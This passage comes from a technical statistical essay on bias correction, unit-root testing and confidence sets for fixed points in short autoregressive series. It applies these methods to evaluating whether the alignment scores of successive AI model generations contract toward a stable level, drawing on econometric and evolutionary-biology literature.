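The simplest correction adds the estimated shortfall back to â. With θ unknown, the corrected estimate is â + (1 + 3â)/n. In Liu-Evans's simulations with n = 35 and a = 0.95, this reduced the shortfall from 0.128 to 0.028 and raised the variance by 17 percent. The root mean squared error, which combines bias and scatter, fell from 0.173 to 0.131. When a was 0.15, there was less bias to remove, and the correction slightly increased the root mean squared error.

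With eight transitions, the correction raises the average estimate in the example only from 0.44 to 0.73, well short of 0.9, because the evaluator calculates the bias from an estimate that is itself too low.

The parametric bootstrap has the same weakness, because it relies on the bias being about the same at the estimated value of a as at the true one. The evaluator simulates many series from the fitted model, estimates a in each, and takes the average error as the bias. *Parameter estimation and bias correction for diffusion processes* (Tang and Chen, 2009) proposed this method for interest-rate models, and in the paper's simulations it reduced both the bias and the mean squared error.

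Indirect inference avoids using the bias at the wrong value. The evaluator simulates series for many candidate values of a and chooses the one whose average estimate matches the estimate from the real data. If Kendall's formula were exact, this would amount to solving it backward:

a = (nâ + 1)/(n − 3)

An estimate of 0.44 then becomes 0.9, as it should. But the formula also multiplies every chance error in â by n/(n − 3), which is 1.6 when n = 8. A standard error of 0.15 would become about 0.25, two and a half times the contraction rate of 0.1.

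The table compares some of Tang and Chen's simulation results, as reproduced by Liu-Evans, for two interest-rate models. In the 10-year model, the noise grows with the level of the interest rate. The true κ is 0.140 per year in the 42-year series and 0.148 in the 10-year series.

| Method | Bias in κ, 42 years | Typical error, 42 years | Bias in κ, 10 years | Typical error, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
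| No correction | +77% | 0.170 | +350% | 0.719 |
| Jackknife | −8% | 0.159 | – | – |
| Bootstrap | +2% | 0.147 | +40% | 0.507 |
| Indirect inference | −11% | 0.116 | +19% | 0.484 |

The 42-year results look excellent, but that series covers more than eight half-lives, while the running example covers only 1.2. The 10-year series is a closer comparison, at about two half-lives. In that series, the corrections removed most of the bias, but the typical error was still more than three times the true κ.

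The bootstrap and indirect inference have a practical advantage for alignment data because the evaluator can start every simulated lineage at the observed first score and add evaluation error of a known size. The correction then doesn't have to assume that the lineage has already settled or that its scores are measured without error.

### The jackknife

Quenouille's jackknife corrects for the bias without a formula for it or any simulation. If the bias is proportional to 1/n, an estimate from half the series has twice the bias of the full-series estimate. Doubling the full-series estimate and subtracting the average of the two half-series estimates therefore cancels the bias.

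Chambers and Kyriacou showed that this assumption fails for a random walk when the regression has no intercept. The first half starts at zero, and its bias is −1.78 divided by its length. The second half starts where the first ended, usually away from zero, which reduces its bias to −1.14 divided by its length. The standard weights therefore remove too little of the bias. In simulations with n = 24, they reduced it only from −0.066 to −0.034. Weights designed for a random walk reduced it to −0.016 but increased the typical error from 0.137 to 0.176. Splitting the series into more, shorter parts gave a lower typical error but left more of the bias.

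The standard weights work as intended for a random walk if the regression includes an intercept, as it must when θ is unknown. But half of an eight-transition series has only four transitions, and the evaluator must estimate both a slope and an intercept from them.

### Median-unbiased estimates

Andrews (1993), in *Exactly Median-Unbiased Estimation of First Order Autoregressive/Unit Root Models*, aimed for an estimate that is as likely to be too high as too low. His method uses the median of the least-squares estimate for each possible a, calculated for series of the same length as the data. The corrected estimate is the a whose median equals the least-squares estimate from the data. If that least-squares estimate is higher than the median for a random walk (a = 1), the corrected estimate is 1.

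With three scores, the median estimate from a settled series rises only from −1 to 0 as the true a rises from −1 to 1. A correction based on this median would therefore change any estimate of 0 or more to 1, and the evaluator would report a random walk.

Andrews assumed that the noise is independent and normally distributed and that −1 < a ≤ 1. Under these assumptions, his method is exact even for very short series and gives exact confidence intervals. It cannot detect a runaway lineage because it never returns a value above 1.

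The correction can change a study's conclusion. *Approximately Median-Unbiased Estimation of Autoregressive Models* (Andrews and Chen, 1994) extended the method and applied it to 14 American macroeconomic series. Under least squares, all 14 had appeared to return to a steady trend, but eight of the corrected estimates indicated a random walk.

### A correction built for short series

Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue (2020), in *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes*, designed their method for series of 10 to 50 observations, where they considered Kendall's linear formula too inaccurate. For each of 191 values of a from −0.95 to 0.95, they simulated 10,000 series, then fitted a curve that converts an estimate into a corrected value. Free software does this conversion, but the example's nine scores fall just below its minimum length.

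With 15 observations, the average bias fell from −0.080 to −0.0015. The variance rose from 0.055 to 0.084, and the typical error rose slightly, from 0.263 to 0.286. These averages understate the bias for slow contraction because they include negative values of a, for which the bias is small or positive. At a = 0.9, Kendall's formula gives a bias of roughly −0.25 for a series of that length.

With 15 observations, the curve converts any estimate above 0.5 to a value close to 1, so a lineage that really loses half of each deviation can receive nearly the same corrected estimate as one that loses almost nothing. Like Andrews's method, this one excludes runaway lineages, because it keeps every corrected value between −1 and 1.

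### When a corrected estimate makes matters worse

Correcting the bias in κ can make forecasts worse. Liu-Evans predicted the US federal funds rate from moving windows of 300 months, using the ordinary estimate of κ and three corrected ones. The typical forecast error rose about ninefold with his own correction, fifteenfold with one based on Tang and Chen's formula, and a hundredfold with the jackknife. Many of the corrected estimates were negative, including the jackknife's in every window. A negative κ describes a process that moves away from its long-run mean, so the forecasts moved further from the mean when the rate was already far from it. Liu-Evans suggests that the methods either removed too much bias or added too much variance when the rate returned slowly to its mean.

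To judge whether alignment contracts at all, an evaluator can use a confidence interval designed for short series, which shows the plausible values of a, rather than rely on a single corrected estimate. Sørbye and colleagues found that, with 10 observations, nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 81 percent of the time before their correction and 98 percent afterward.

Zhou and Yu estimated κ at 0.26 per year from monthly federal funds data covering 1954 to 2002. A conventional confidence interval excluded zero, which would mean that interest rates return to a stable level. But the interval they derived for a fixed time span included zero, so almost half a century of data was still compatible with a random walk.

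## Why slow contraction toward a nearby point looks like a random walk

An unbiased estimate of the retention factor a can still be too imprecise to use. Its precision depends mostly on how far the lineage is from its fixed point during the observed generations. Close to the fixed point, a slow pull moves the score so little that the random steps hide it.

### How much each transition reveals

Let d(t) = x(t) − θ be the distance from θ. If the evaluator knows θ and sees the true scores, each transition gives an estimate of a, d(t+1)/d(t), which equals a + w(t+1)/d(t). The noise w has standard deviation q, so the estimate has a standard error of q/|d(t)|. In the running example, the standard error from the first transition is 0.1 if the lineage starts 1 above θ and 0.5 if it starts 0.2 above.

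To combine the transitions, the evaluator weights each estimate by its precision, which is one over the squared standard error, or d(t)²/q². (The weighted average is the least-squares slope.) Precisions add up, and statisticians call their expected total the Fisher information about a:

I(a) = Σ E[d(t)²]/q²

The sum runs over the n generations that have a successor, and the standard error of a is roughly 1/√I(a). The expected squared distance has two parts:

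E[d(t)²] = a²ᵗd(0)² + q²(1 − a²ᵗ)/(1 − a²)

The first part is what remains of the starting distance. The second is the spread that training noise has built up since the start. With a = 0.9, q = 0.1 and eight transitions, the large-sample approximations are:

| Starting distance | Sum of expected squared distances | Standard error of a | Contraction rate in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.48 | 0.047 | 2.1 |
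| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.165 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.226 | 0.4 |

The evaluator has to detect a pull of (1 − a)d(t) against noise of size q, so detection depends on distance, contraction rate and noise together. The pull is 0.1 per generation at distance 1, as large as the noise, but falls to 0.02 at distance 0.2, a fifth of the noise. Faster contraction would be easier to detect in the lineage that starts near the fixed point, even though its distances would shrink sooner. With a = 0.5, the standard error rises to about 0.27, but the contraction rate of 0.5 is then 1.9 standard errors from zero.

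A lineage that starts at its fixed point provides the least information. Only random steps move it away from that point, so they create the deviations that the evaluator needs but also obscure the return from them. The two effects cancel exactly, so q drops out of the formula. Halving the generation noise would cut the standard error from 0.047 to 0.024 for the far start and from 0.165 to 0.107 for the near start, but would leave it at 0.226 for a start at θ.

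The far-start lineage also becomes less informative as it contracts. Its first three transitions provide 56 percent of the information from all eight. Once a lineage has settled, about 19 transitions provide as much information as one transition at distance 1.

All of this assumes the evaluator knows θ. Estimating θ from the same scores removes most of the advantage of the far start and raises the standard error from 0.047 to between 0.15 and 0.2.

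### Testing for a random walk

The null hypothesis here is that the lineage follows a random walk. The evaluator chooses a statistic, works out how it would vary if the lineage followed a random walk, and rejects the null hypothesis if the observed value is extreme enough. At the usual 5 percent level, the evaluator rejects a true random walk one time in 20. The power of the test is the probability of rejecting the random walk when the lineage does contract.

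A simple test uses only the total change over eight generations. If q is known to be 0.1 and there is no evaluation error or drift, a random walk falls by more than 0.47 in 5 percent of runs. The far-start lineage falls by 0.57 on average and passes that threshold in about 69 percent of runs. The near-start lineage passes it in only 4.5 percent, so the test would reject a random walk slightly less often for this contracting lineage than for a real random walk. The pull toward θ lowers the score a little on average, but it also keeps large falls from building up.

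Even the 69 percent is too optimistic, because a random walk can drift. With an intercept of −0.07, a random walk starting at 1 also falls by about 0.57 in eight generations. The two explanations differ only in the shape of the path, since contraction slows near the fixed point while drift continues at a constant rate. After four generations, the expected score is 0.66 for the contracting lineage and 0.72 for the drifting one, a gap smaller than the noise of a single generation.

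The standard test looks for that slowing down. Economists say that a series with a = 1 has a unit root, and the statisticians David Dickey and Wayne Fuller developed the best-known test for one in the 1970s. It regresses each change on the score before it:

x(t+1) − x(t) = b + (a − 1)x(t) + w(t+1)

If the lineage contracts, high scores tend to be followed by falls and low scores by rises, so the coefficient a − 1 is negative. The Dickey–Fuller t statistic is the estimate of this coefficient divided by its standard error, and the test rejects the random walk if the statistic is sufficiently negative.

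Under a random walk, this statistic is not normally distributed, however long the series, so the 5 percent threshold of −1.645 used in ordinary regression does not apply. The standard error depends on the sum of squared distances from the sample average, and in a random walk a few long swings dominate that sum, so the sum never becomes predictable. The estimate of a also tends to be too low. With an intercept in the regression, the correct threshold in a long series is about −2.86, and using −1.645 would reject true random walks nearly half the time.

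Dickey and Fuller (1981), in *Likelihood Ratio Statistics for Autoregressive Time Series with a Unit Root*, extended the approach to test jointly whether a = 1 and b = 0, and estimated thresholds for both short and long series. Rejecting this joint hypothesis could mean drift rather than contraction. They also studied a model with a time trend. The software company NAG notes in its documentation that only simulation can give the exact probability for a series of a given length, and supplies look-up tables to save time.

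Ecologists who test for density dependence face the same problem. Dennis and Taper (1994), in *Density Dependence in Time Series Observations of Natural Populations*, used a null hypothesis that allows exponential growth, exponential decline or a random walk, so that steady drift alone would not count as density dependence. They set their test's thresholds by simulating many populations from the fitted null model. They also showed by simulation that some earlier tests too often either rejected true null hypotheses or missed real density dependence.

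### Power in series of 100 observations

Elliott, Rothenberg and Stock (1996), in *Efficient Tests for an Autoregressive Unit Root*, calculated the highest power that any test of this kind could reach in a long series, then designed a modified Dickey–Fuller test that comes very close to it. The table gives the power of both tests for 100 observations, first in theory and then in simulations with independent noise. The unknown mean of the series corresponds to an unknown θ, and every series started at that mean.

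| True a | Standard test, theory | Standard test, simulated | Modified test, theory | Modified test, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 12% | 10% | 32% | 28% |
| 0.90 | 31% | 22% | 75% | 60% |
| 0.80 | 85% | 59% | 100% | 93% |

The middle row has the same retention factor as the running example. Even with 100 perfectly measured generations, the standard test would miss the contraction in most runs. In large samples, using it instead of the best available test is like throwing away almost half the observations. Testing parallel lineages together can raise the power, provided they share the same succession map.

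Evaluation error also makes tests reject true random walks too often. Elliott and colleagues simulated random processes with a = 1 in which successive changes were negatively correlated, as they are in a random walk measured with error. Two of their settings match evaluation errors of about 1.4 and 4.5 times the generation noise. At a nominal 5 percent level, the standard test wrongly rejected a = 1 in 8 percent of series in the first setting and 46 percent in the second.

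Those rates would have been worse if the regression had not included at least three earlier changes as extra variables, which absorb some of the correlation. An evaluator with nine scores can't use this correction. Including three earlier changes leaves only five usable transitions for estimating five coefficients, so the regression fits the data perfectly and a standard error can't be calculated.

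Dennis and Taper reported that their ecological test seemed robust to measurement error, and that some kinds of error increased its power. Higher power is useful only if the false-alarm rate stays the same. An evaluator should check that rate by simulating random walks with the same measurement error as the actual evaluation.

### Why n(1 − a) sets the limit

Phillips (1986), in *Towards a Unified Asymptotic Theory for Autoregression*, developed a theory of series in which a is close to 1. Ordinary large-sample theory holds a fixed while the number of transitions n grows. Any a below 1 then eventually becomes easy to tell from a random walk, which is little help to someone with a short series. Phillips instead measured the distance from a random walk relative to the length of the series. In the notation used here, the key quantity is

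c = n(1 − a)

The theory, now called local-to-unity theory, keeps c fixed as n grows. A positive c means contraction, zero means a random walk, and a negative c means a runaway process. (Phillips used the opposite sign.) The theory covers all three cases, whereas earlier theory treated the random walk as a special case where the usual results break down.

When a is near 1, c largely determines the share of the starting deviation that remains at the end of the series, because that share is aⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᶜ. In the running example, c = 0.8 and the share is 0.43. A series of 80 transitions with a = 0.99 has the same c and a share of 0.45. A test for contraction has about the same power in both cases if the starting distances are the same relative to the long-run spread.

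The information formula leads to the same quantity. For a settled lineage, the expected squared distance is always q²/(1 − a²), so the contraction rate divided by its standard error is

√(n(1 − a)/(1 + a))

When a is near 1, this is about √(c/2), which depends on n and a only through c. For c = 0.8 it is about 0.6.

Elliott and colleagues found that when the mean is unknown and the series starts close to it, the best possible test at the 5 percent level reaches 50 percent power at c = 7. The standard Dickey–Fuller test needs a c of about 13.4, which is 1.91 times as large. For a = 0.9, that means 70 and 134 transitions, or roughly ten and twenty half-lives. With eight transitions, c would reach 7 only if the lineage removed 87.5 percent of every deviation each generation. The approximation is poor for contraction that fast, but it shows that the running example is far from the range where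 these tests work.

Scoring extra checkpoints within each generation does not raise c much, just as it does not reduce the bias. Perron and Shiller, in *Testing the Random Walk Hypothesis*, tabulated the power of several tests on series that covered a fixed period with different numbers of observations. The power of the regression-based tests depended more on the length of the period than on the number of observations, over a wide range of parameter values. The power of a runs test, which uses only the pattern of ups and downs, fell rapidly once the observations became too frequent.

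### How the starting value changes the test

A long starting distance makes contraction easier to see, but only if the test uses that distance. Muller and Elliott (2003), in *Tests for Unit Roots and the Initial Condition*, showed that popular tests differ mainly in the starting distances for which they work well. If a = 1, the starting value only shifts the whole series up or down, but if the lineage contracts, the starting distance adds a curve that decays toward θ, which a test can use as a signal.

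They measured the starting distance in units of the long-run spread and studied values of c from 5 to 25. The power of the Dickey–Fuller tests rises with the starting distance. The tests that Elliott and colleagues recommended have the highest power when the lineage starts at θ, but almost none when it starts more than two long-run spreads away. At c = 10 with a start at θ, a version of the Dickey–Fuller test based on the estimate of a itself had a power of 45.9 percent, and the best test had 75.6 percent.

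The tests with the best power when a lineage starts near θ locate the fixed point largely from the first scores. If the lineage starts far away, they measure distances from the wrong place, and a return to θ looks like wandering away from the start. The 1996 simulations show a milder version of this problem. When series with a = 0.9 started at a random point of their long-run distribution instead of at the mean, the power of the modified test dropped from 60 to 37 percent, while the power of the standard test barely changed.

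In the running example, the far start is 4.4 long-run spreads from θ and the near start is 0.9. An evaluator who knew this would use a Dickey–Fuller test for the first and a modified test for the second. But an evaluator who doesn't know θ doesn't know the starting distance either, and Muller and Elliott point out that it can't be estimated from the series precisely enough to choose a test without losing power. They recommend Dickey–Fuller tests only if there are compelling reasons to expect a start far from equilibrium, and otherwise suggest tests designed for a start drawn from the long-run distribution. A company might have a compelling reason to expect a far start if it had just deliberately altered the first model's alignment.

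The evaluator should make this choice before looking at the scores. Running several tests and reporting whichever one rejects a random walk would raise the false-alarm rate above 5 percent. Searching for a test that is better for every starting distance isn't worthwhile either, because the popular tests are already close to the best for some range of distances.

### What a failure to reject means

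When a test has low power, failing to reject a random walk is only weak evidence that nothing pulls the score back. A test at the 5 percent level fails to reject a true random walk 95 percent of the time. If its power is 12 percent, it also fails to reject a random walk 88 percent of the time when the score is in fact contracting. Failing to reject therefore multiplies the odds in favour of a random walk by 0.95/0.88, or about 1.08. Someone who began with even odds would move from 50 to 52 percent.

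The 12 percent power is for the standard test at c = 5. At c = 0.8, the power from a start near θ must be even lower, so the result would be even weaker evidence. Low power also weakens the evidence from a rejection. If the test rejects 12 percent of the time under contraction and 5 percent of the time under a random walk, a rejection multiplies the odds of contraction by only 2.4.

Financial economists had a version of this argument about share prices. If prices always equal the best forecast of future payments, returns should be largely unpredictable, and many researchers took their failure to find patterns in returns as support for efficient markets. *Do We Really Know That Financial Markets Are Efficient?* (1982) showed that the usual tests have very low power in markets where investors look far ahead. Prices could differ substantially and persistently from their proper value without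 producing detectable patterns in returns. The paper adds that speculators have the same difficulty detecting these errors, so they may be unable to correct them.

An evaluator of the near-start lineage could instead make a = 0.9 the null hypothesis, and would usually fail to reject that too. If the evaluator knows θ and the estimate of a equals the true value, 0.9, an interval of two standard errors on each side runs from about 0.57 to 1.23. At the lower end, deviations halve in 1.2 generations, while at the upper end they grow by 23 percent per generation. Reporting this result as "no evidence of contraction" would be misleading without adding that there is no evidence against rapid contraction either.

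A real lineage is unlikely to have a retention factor of exactly 1. *Estimation and Inference with Near Unit Roots* makes the same point about economic series, where assuming an exact unit root is convenient but often too restrictive. It is therefore more useful to estimate how large the contraction rate could be, which a test of a = 1 does not show.

### A dispute in evolutionary biology

Evolutionary biologists have argued over what to conclude when a test does reject the random walk. They compare traits such as body size across living species using a phylogeny, which is a family tree whose branch lengths represent time. Under Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk, closely related species resemble each other because they have had little time to diverge. Under the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a pull toward an optimum gradually erases the effect of shared ancestry.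 Biologists often fit both models and keep the one a test favours.

Cooper, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *A cautionary note on the use of Ornstein Uhlenbeck models in macroevolutionary studies*, measured how often this procedure finds a pull that isn't there. They simulated 56,000 phylogenies with between 25 and 1,000 species and let a trait evolve on each by Brownian motion. They compared the Brownian and Ornstein-Uhlenbeck models with a likelihood ratio test at a nominal 5 percent level. With 25 species and constant rates of speciation and extinction, the test rejected Brownian motion 9.3 to 11.1 percent of the time. When speciation accelerated rapidly toward the present, it did so 19.1 percent of the time. The false positive rate was generally acceptable only with more than 200 species, while half of the published studies they surveyed used 58 or fewer.

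Measurement error had a much larger effect. To simulate it, they added random variation equal to what the trait would accumulate over 1, 5 or 10 percent of the tree's height, which is the time from the common ancestor to the present. The test favoured a pull in the following shares of cases:

| Number of species | No error | 1% error | 5% error | 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.5% | 15.7% | 31.8% | 47.8% |
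| 100 | 7.8% | 25.1% | 80.7% | 95.7% |

More data made it more likely that the better fit would be mistaken for evidence of an evolutionary pull, because a larger tree makes it easier to detect that the data are not pure Brownian motion. Cooper and colleagues note that rejecting pure Brownian motion is correct here, since the data also contain error. The error in the running example is of a similar size. Over eight transitions a random walk accumulates a variance of 8q², and an evaluation error of r = q has a variance 12.5 percent as large.

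They also tried a Bayesian comparison, which favoured a pull in only 0.8 to 2.1 percent of the error-free 25-species trees. They took this low rate as a possible sign of low power. But with 5 percent error, the comparison favoured a pull in 10.9 percent of trees with 25 species and 36.4 percent of those with 100.

In *A Cautionary Note on "A Cautionary Note on the Use of Ornstein Uhlenbeck Models"*, Grabowski, Pienaar and colleagues (2023) replied that these results had wrongly turned biologists against a useful model. Its main use is to find out whether species in different environments have different optima, which the simulations did not examine. They also argued that rejection rates are the wrong measure, because a fitted pull with a half-life longer than the tree's height is practically the same as Brownian motion.

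They repeated the simulations with 50 runs for each type of tree and found similar rejection rates, 8 to 16 percent with 25 species. They then looked at the estimated half-lives and a support interval containing every half-life that fits nearly as well as the best one. With 25 species, both the best estimate and the whole interval were below the tree's height in only 2 to 4 percent of runs. In another 2 to 10 percent, the best estimate was below the tree's height but the interval extended beyond it, to at most three times that height. A careful biologist would have reported these cases as uncertain.

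The median half-life across all runs was longer than the tree's height for every type of tree, which supports their argument in general. But it doesn't hold for the runs that matter most, those in which the test rejected Brownian motion. In the worst setting, this happened in eight of 50 runs, and the best estimates of the half-life in those eight were mostly far below the tree's height. Someone who looked only at these estimates would have wrongly inferred a strong pull. The support intervals prevented this error in seven of the eight runs because they extended beyond the tree's height.

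The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Cooper and colleagues had also observed that the favoured model was often indistinguishable from Brownian motion, and advised biologists to examine the half-life. Grabowski and colleagues accept that estimates from small trees are often inaccurate and that ignoring measurement error leads to wrong conclusions. In their simulations, accounting for measurement error in the model reduced this problem.

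Cooper and colleagues give good reasons to distrust a standard threshold when there are only a few noisy scores. Their percentages do not apply to model lineages, because 25 related species observed at one time are a different kind of data from nine successive generations. But an evaluator can still use the remedy, which is to simulate random walks with the same length, starting score and evaluation error as the real series, and set the threshold from those simulations.

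Grabowski and colleagues' advice to report a half-life with its interval is also sound, but in such a short series the interval will rarely support a claim of contraction. If we treat the eight transitions as the tree's height, the example's half-life of 6.6 generations is 0.82 of that height, so the true process only just counts as different from a random walk. Even from the far start with θ known, the whole interval would lie below the limit for that distinction in only about one run in 20.

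Their claim that the choice between the two models is "largely fictitious" is harder to accept for AI lineages. A biologist describing past evolution loses little by confusing a very slow pull with no pull, because the two produce nearly the same data over the period studied. A developer has to decide whether to let a lineage continue beyond the generations already observed. With q = 0.1, the spread of a random walk reaches 0.71 after 50 generations, while the spread of a lineage with a = 0.9 stays within 0.23.

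## Locating the fixed point and forecasting the long run

A developer who lets a lineage run for dozens of generations relies on the level at which it will settle. In the linear model, that level is the fixed point θ. The evaluator estimates θ indirectly, by fitting a line that relates each score to the next and extending it to find θ. When a lineage contracts slowly, small errors in the line become very large errors in θ.

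### The fixed point as a ratio

Regressing each score on the one before it gives estimates of the intercept and the slope of the line b + a·x. Since b equals (1 − a)θ, the estimate of the fixed point is

θ̂ = b̂/(1 − â)

On a graph of each score against its predecessor, θ is the point where the fitted line crosses the diagonal, where the score stays the same. With a slope of a = 0.9, the two lines meet at a narrow angle, so if noise raises the fitted line by 0.05, the crossing moves by 0.05/0.1, or 0.5. With a = 0.99, it moves by 5. With a = 1, the lines are parallel and never cross, unless the intercept b is zero and they coincide.

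Another way to write the estimate uses x̄, the average of the eight scores that have a successor, and D, the average change per generation:

θ̂ = x̄ + D/(1 − â)

In the running example, the expected values for the far start are x̄ = 0.71 and D = −0.071, so â = 0.9 gives the correct fixed point, 0. But the short-series bias would lower â to about 0.75 for this lineage, and θ̂ would then be 0.43, the same as the expected ninth score. The evaluator would conclude that the decline was over when the lineage had covered only 57 percent of the distance to θ.

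To find the approximate variance of θ̂, suppose that the errors in the fitted line are small. The error in θ̂ is then the error in the line's height at θ, divided by 1 − a. Part of the height error comes from the line's general level, which has variance q²/n. The rest comes from the slope, whose variance is q²/S, where S is the sum of squared distances of the scores from x̄. The slope error counts in proportion to the distance between x̄ and θ. Together:

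Var(θ̂) ≈ q²/(1 − a)² × [1/n + (θ − x̄)²/S]

For the far start, S is about 0.32 and the standard error of θ̂ is about 1.3. The range within two standard errors of the true value covers long-run failure rates from 0.07 percent to 12 percent. For the near start, S is only about 0.09, but the standard error is smaller, about 0.6, because the scores lie close to θ and the evaluator doesn't have to extend the line as far.

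In a settled lineage, x̄ is close to θ, and the standard error simplifies to q/((1 − a)√n). Lowering this error to 0.1 takes about 100 generations if a = 0.9 and about 10,000 if a = 0.99.

These figures are still too favourable for the example, because the derivation assumed that errors in â are small compared with 1 − a. Here the standard error of â is larger than 1 − a. In some runs â is so close to 1 that θ̂ is enormous, and in others â exceeds 1, which puts θ̂ on the wrong side of the scores. If the errors in b̂ and â are normally distributed, the ratio θ̂ has no finite variance.

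### Three fixed points for the same eight scores

Many combinations of a and θ imply the same average change per generation, and they form a likelihood ridge. The table shows the predicted scores under three of these combinations for a lineage that starts at 1.

| a | θ | After 2 | After 4 | After 6 | After 8 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
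| 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| 0.97 | −1.66 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.42 | −1.08 |

Over the first eight generations, no two of the predicted paths are more than about 0.08 apart, less than the noise of a single generation. Nine perfectly measured scores would typically favour the true pair over either of the others by a likelihood factor of only 1.1 to 1.2. Yet the three pairs give long-run failure rates of 0.7, 1 and 5 percent.

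Along the ridge, θ = x̄ + D/(1 − a). θ goes to minus infinity as a approaches 1 from below, and comes down from plus infinity as a increases past 1. With a = 1.05, θ is about 2.1, and the lineage is falling because it is moving away from a fixed point above it. Over eight generations, a slow approach to a distant low fixed point, a steady drift and the early stage of a runaway all look alike.

The ridge also works in the other direction, so not knowing θ makes a harder to estimate, especially from the far start. In the example the large-sample approximations are:

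| Start | Standard error of a, θ known | Standard error of a, θ unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 above θ | 0.047 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 above θ | 0.165 | 0.33 |

For the far start, the contraction rate of 0.1 falls from about two standard errors to just over half of one.

Even rough outside knowledge of θ would recover much of this loss. With an independent estimate of θ that had a standard error of 0.3, the standard error of a for the far start would drop from 0.18 to about 0.06. It is hard to say where such an estimate would come from, since the lineage has not yet reached θ. Using lineages that start on both sides of θ is a more practical remedy.

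### Confidence sets without an end

The statistician E. C. Fieller worked out in the 1950s how to put confidence limits on a ratio. His method avoids dividing by the uncertain denominator. For each candidate value θ₀, the evaluator asks whether the fitted line is compatible with no expected change at that score. The estimated change there is

D − (1 − â)(θ₀ − x̄)

and its standard error is q√(1/n + (θ₀ − x̄)²/S). The confidence set contains every θ₀ at which the estimated change is within about two standard errors of zero.

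Far from the data, the estimated change and its standard error both grow in proportion to the distance from x̄, the change at the rate 1 − â and its standard error at a rate equal to the standard error of â. If the estimated contraction rate, 1 − â, is less than two standard errors from zero, all sufficiently distant candidates remain in the set, so the set is unbounded. It is bounded only if an ordinary t test would reject a = 1.

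If the estimates for the far start equal the true values, the set contains every number except those between about 0.71 and 0.84. The lineage fell through that range too steadily for its fixed point to be there. If the total fall had been 0.54 instead of 0.57, with the same slope, the set would have included that range too. For the near start, the set is the whole line. By the formula for settled lineages, the set typically becomes bounded only after about 76 generations when a = 0.9.

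The guide *Ratios* (2007) distinguishes these two kinds of unbounded set. If the set excludes only a middle range, the researcher has learned little from the data, and if it covers the whole line, the researcher has learned nothing about the ratio at that confidence level. An evaluator should report such a result as it stands, because replacing it with a finite interval would hide the main finding.

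Fieller's limits are exact for ordinary regressions with normal noise, and *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) extends them to a much wider class of distributions. In a lineage, however, each score is the outcome of one step and the predictor for the next. The two-standard-error threshold is therefore only approximate when a is near 1, for the same reason that the Dickey–Fuller test needs special thresholds.

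An exact alternative is available if the evaluator knows q and sees the true scores. For any candidate pair (a, θ), the evaluator can calculate the eight random steps as the gaps between the scores and their predicted values. If the pair is correct, these steps are independent draws with standard deviation q, and the sum of their squares exceeds 15.5q² only 5 percent of the time. The pairs whose sum stays within this limit form a 95 percent joint confidence set for a and θ. A method called projection then takes all the θ values in that set as a valid confidence set for θ. This works for any series length and any a, but the confidence sets are wider than necessary and can also be unbounded.

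### Why no finite interval is guaranteed to work

Statisticians have looked for methods that always produce a finite interval. Gleser and Hwang (1987), in *The Nonexistence of 100(1 − α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter*, proved that in several kinds of problem none can succeed. One kind covers most regressions in which the predictor itself contains measurement error, as it does whenever an evaluator regresses one measured alignment score on another. No interval for the key parameters can have both a finite expected length and a positive guaranteed coverage. (Coverage is the share of repeated experiments in which the interval contains the true value.)

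Dufour (1997), in *Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics with Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models*, extended the theorem to cases that include the fixed point. He shows that if a regression's errors follow a first-order autoregression, the data cannot identify its constant term when the retention factor a is 1. With no other variables in the regression, that constant is the fixed point θ. Any valid 95 percent confidence set for such a parameter must be unbounded about 95 percent of the time when a is close enough to 1, and must have some chance of being unbounded for every other value of a.

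A lineage whose score falls by about 0.07 per generation might be approaching a fixed point at −10 with a = 0.9935, or one at −1,000 with a = 0.99993. Over eight generations, the two would produce almost indistinguishable scores, and both would look like a random walk with steady drift. An interval that usually contains −1,000 when the fixed point is there must therefore also usually contain it when the fixed point is at −10. The same argument applies to −1,000,000 and beyond, so an interval that is always finite must miss the fixed point when it is far enough away. Its guaranteed (worst-case) coverage is therefore zero.

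The familiar interval of the estimate plus or minus two standard errors still works well if contraction is fast or the series is long, but an evaluator would have to know a already to tell whether either condition holds well enough to trust it. Hwang and Liu (1992), in *Existence and nonexistence theorems of finite diameter sequential confidence regions*, make the related point that an interval can have good coverage in the large-sample limit and still have a minimum coverage of zero at every fixed sample size. The sample needed for good coverage grows without limit as the problem approaches the case where the data can't identify the parameter.

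Dufour also shows that some apparent ways around this problem fail. Assuming a is less than 1 doesn't help, because a can still be arbitrarily close to 1. A bootstrap that always produces a finite interval doesn't help either. Assuming a is at most 0.95 would help, since θ could then be no further from x̄ than 20 times the true average pull. But the interval would then be finite because of an assumption about a, the quantity in dispute, and the evaluator should say so.

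Publishing only the bounded intervals would also be a mistake. *Ratios* explains that an unbounded set counts as containing the true value, so Fieller's method reaches 95 percent coverage partly through its unbounded sets. Coverage among the bounded intervals alone can be arbitrarily low. If several companies analysed their lineages this way and published only the results that gave a definite fixed point, readers could not rely on the stated 95 percent.

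The same theorems apply to the long-run effect of a permanent change, which economists call a long-run multiplier. If a developer improves the training recipe so that the intercept b rises by 0.05, the fixed point rises by 0.05/(1 − a). This increase is 0.5 if a = 0.9 and 1 if a = 0.95. An evaluator might measure the immediate gain quite well but still be unable to put a finite bound on the eventual gain.

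### Optimum and ancestor in evolutionary biology

Evolutionary biologists have a harder version of this problem when estimating their optimum, θ, because they usually observe a trait only in living species. *Asymptotic Theory with Hierarchical Autocorrelation* (Ho and Ané, 2013) starts from a puzzling result by Cooper and Purvis, who had body sizes for 3,473 mammal species but still lacked the statistical power to distinguish natural selection from neutral evolution.

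Ho and Ané proved that when all the species are observed at the same time and their common ancestor lived a bounded time ago, no estimator of the optimum converges to the true value as the number of species grows. All the species inherit part of the ancestor's deviation from the optimum. Averaging across species removes their separate random changes but not this shared deviation. The remaining uncertainty is greatest when the pull toward the optimum is weak.

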